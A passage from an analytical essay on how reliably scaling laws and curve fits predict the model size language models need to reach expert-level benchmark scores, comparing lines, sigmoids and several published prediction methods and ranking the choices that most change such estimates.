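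This limit is a fraction of information, so an R* of 0.8 does not mean a maximum test score of 80%. A tie between five models is also weak evidence that they have reached any limit. They may share training data, or developers may have stopped trying to improve scores on an old test. Still, if some tasks have limits below 100%, a forecaster who assumes that every test has a maximum of 100% will overestimate the required size or find that no size is enough.

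### Lines and sigmoids on the same scores

The early MMLU results are a good test of how much the choice of curve affects the estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%. Three curves through those scores give the following parameter counts for the expert baseline of 89.8%.

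| Curve | Parameters for 89.8% |
|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to all four models | 3,900 trillion |
| Straight line through the two largest | 140 trillion |
| Sigmoid from 25% to 100% through the two largest | 1.9 trillion |

The sigmoid looks impressive in hindsight, since the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 90.1% with 1.6 trillion parameters. Some of that agreement is luck, because V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model trained on about a hundred times as much text as GPT-3, and the sigmoid's slope depends on whether a score of 26.0% is really better than guessing. In the same paper, a model called UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, because its developers had trained it further on other question-answering tests.

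The way a model answers can move the curve as much as its training does. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, fits separate curves to scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without written reasoning steps. The curve without them reaches 90% at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the curve with them at about 6 × 10^24. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means 4.5 trillion and 230 billion parameters respectively. The 4.5 trillion figure is much less certain because it is well beyond the range of the models they tested.

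The 2022 loss formula, which adds the size and data penalties together, is another source of uncertainty. Majumdar derives a formula in which only the larger penalty counts. Under that formula, extra text would not improve a model that is too small, and reaching a given loss would require a fixed minimum size. But Majumdar's formula is a theoretical result that rests on assumptions about the structure of tasks, and the 2022 formula has much more experimental support.

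### How often scores follow a simple trend

Forecasters usually assume that a lower loss leads to better scores in a regular way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this on 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a close fit to

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where y is the score and x measures how badly a model predicts a separate sample of text. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, fitted well. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend at all.

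The trend also changed with details that forecasters rarely consider. On CoQA, a reading test, models trained on one collection of web text improved faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that offered more answer choices.

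The 39% figure doesn't mean that the other 61% of tasks are unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues counted tasks with an S-shaped curve as irregular, because a simple trend fitted to the early part would miss the later rise. Other tasks seemed to show no trend because the models tested were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but a clearer one in another that tested a wider range of models. Even so, the result makes it hard to predict when a model will pass experts on most tasks, because that requires forecasting individual tasks as well as the average.

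### Sudden gains

Some BIG-bench tasks show almost no progress until models reach a certain size. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) collects tasks on which Google's PaLM stayed roughly flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters, then improved sharply at 540 billion, less than nine times the size of the second model. A forecaster who had seen only the two smaller models would have wrongly concluded that size made no difference on these tasks.

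*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author contributed to BIG-bench, reports that scores on the benchmark's knowledge-dependent tasks tended to rise gradually. Sudden jumps were more common on tasks with several steps, or with a strict scoring rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from such scoring rules, as in Lohn's multiplication example. Lourie and colleagues accept that a different measure can remove some jumps, but point out that others have persisted under every measure researchers tried.

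A steep but smooth curve can also look like a step when too few models are tested, such as five spread over several orders of magnitude. Ruan and colleagues filled in the gaps with dozens of public models and found smooth sigmoids on four BIG-bench tasks where other researchers had described sudden improvement.

They also tried to predict the rise. They used each model's results on standard tests to place it on a few scales of general ability, then related those scales to scores on the new task, instead of plotting scores against compute. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for models stronger than those used to fit the curves.

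| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The improvement is large, and it held up on 20 models released after the researchers published their predictions. But the method needs the stronger model's scores on other tests, which aren't available until that model is trained. Predicting ability from size is still the difficult part, partly because the relationship depends on the model family. On the researchers' main scale of ability, Llama 2 models gained 0.52 for each tenfold increase in compute, and OPT models gained 0.13. At those rates, an improvement that took ten times the compute for Llama 2 would take 10,000 times the compute for OPT.

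### How far ahead anyone has predicted

Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) covers eleven model designs over five orders of magnitude of compute. When Owen predicted the performance of models with ten times more compute, he was typically off by 6 percentage points for the BIG-Bench Hard average and 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

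Those errors matter more near the top of the scale. On the curve with a slope of 1.5, scoring 84% instead of 90% corresponds to a model less than half the size, and scoring 96% corresponds to one about 4.5 times as large. So even if a forecast of the average is accurate to within 6 points, the largest size that might be required is about ten times the smallest.

More recent methods have smaller errors, but most of them also address easier prediction problems. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added prompt length to their formula, since models do better with more worked examples. They fitted it to versions of two Llama 2 models and tested it on five others with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 15 predictions were off by about 6 points on average, and one was off by 26. The paper describes the test as spanning three orders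 of magnitude of compute, but the compute figures it lists for the five models differ by a factor of only about 80.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how scores develop, instead of choosing a formula. The network uses a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run, and the probabilities the model gives to individual words in a sample of text, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the model's true future loss.

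They also tested the broken power laws that Caballero had recommended to Finnveden. These can bend in more ways than a logistic curve, but they did better on only four of the ten tests listed in the paper. Both kinds of curve had errors about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models than on models like those used to fit them. So flexible curves don't seem to solve Finnveden's problem by themselves, though his question was about the top of the curve and these tests used fairly small models.

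When Zhang and colleagues tested their sigmoids on later models, the share of models below the curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute. The tests did not include larger models.

| Method | What it was fitted to | What it predicted | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Smaller models | An average, with ten times the compute | 6 points |
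| Ruan and colleagues | 47 weaker models | Single tasks for stronger models, given their other scores | 6–11 points |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Two models with varied prompts | Three kinds of task for five other models | 6 points |
| Hu and colleagues | The first fifth of a training run | The rest of the same run | 2 points |

The best method has the shortest range, and because it needs a partly trained model, it can't be used to estimate how large a model should be before training begins. Owen's test is the only one that resembles the task Finnveden and the others set themselves, and it extrapolated by one order of magnitude in compute. Finnveden's 95% target was three orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, and Barnett and Besiroglu's median case was more than eleven beyond Chinchilla.

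### Which choices matter most

The following examples rank the choices by how much each can change the number of parameters.

| Choice | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve, with scores near the bottom | Line or sigmoid through two GPT-2 scores on MATH | 10^16 |
| Length of text a model must imitate | 1,000 or 100,000 tokens | 10^6 |
| Kind of task | About 90% on MATH-500 or on Li's obscure facts | 1,000 |
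| Target score | 90% or 99% | 40–1,600 |
| Number of tasks | Half of the subjects or all of them | 200 |
| Scaling law | Finnveden's forecast with the 2020 or 2022 laws | 33 |
| Parameters counted | Total or active in V4-Pro | 33 |
| Way of answering | GSM8K without or with written steps | 20 |
| Meaning of "required" | Compute-optimal or smallest possible | 10 |
| Faulty questions | MMLU with or without a corrected baseline | 5 |

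The order is approximate, because some rows come from measurements and others from worked examples. The factors also overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the uncertainty. For instance, harder tasks often have lower starting scores, which makes the choice of curve more important.

The choice of curve would rank much lower for a test on which models already do fairly well. On MMLU, where GPT-3 had begun to improve, the estimates from the line and the sigmoid through the same two scores differ by a factor of about 70 instead of 10^16. Better data can keep reducing the error from the choice of curve, but can't determine which tasks to include or how high to set the threshold. Those two choices alone can still change the estimate by a factor of a thousand.
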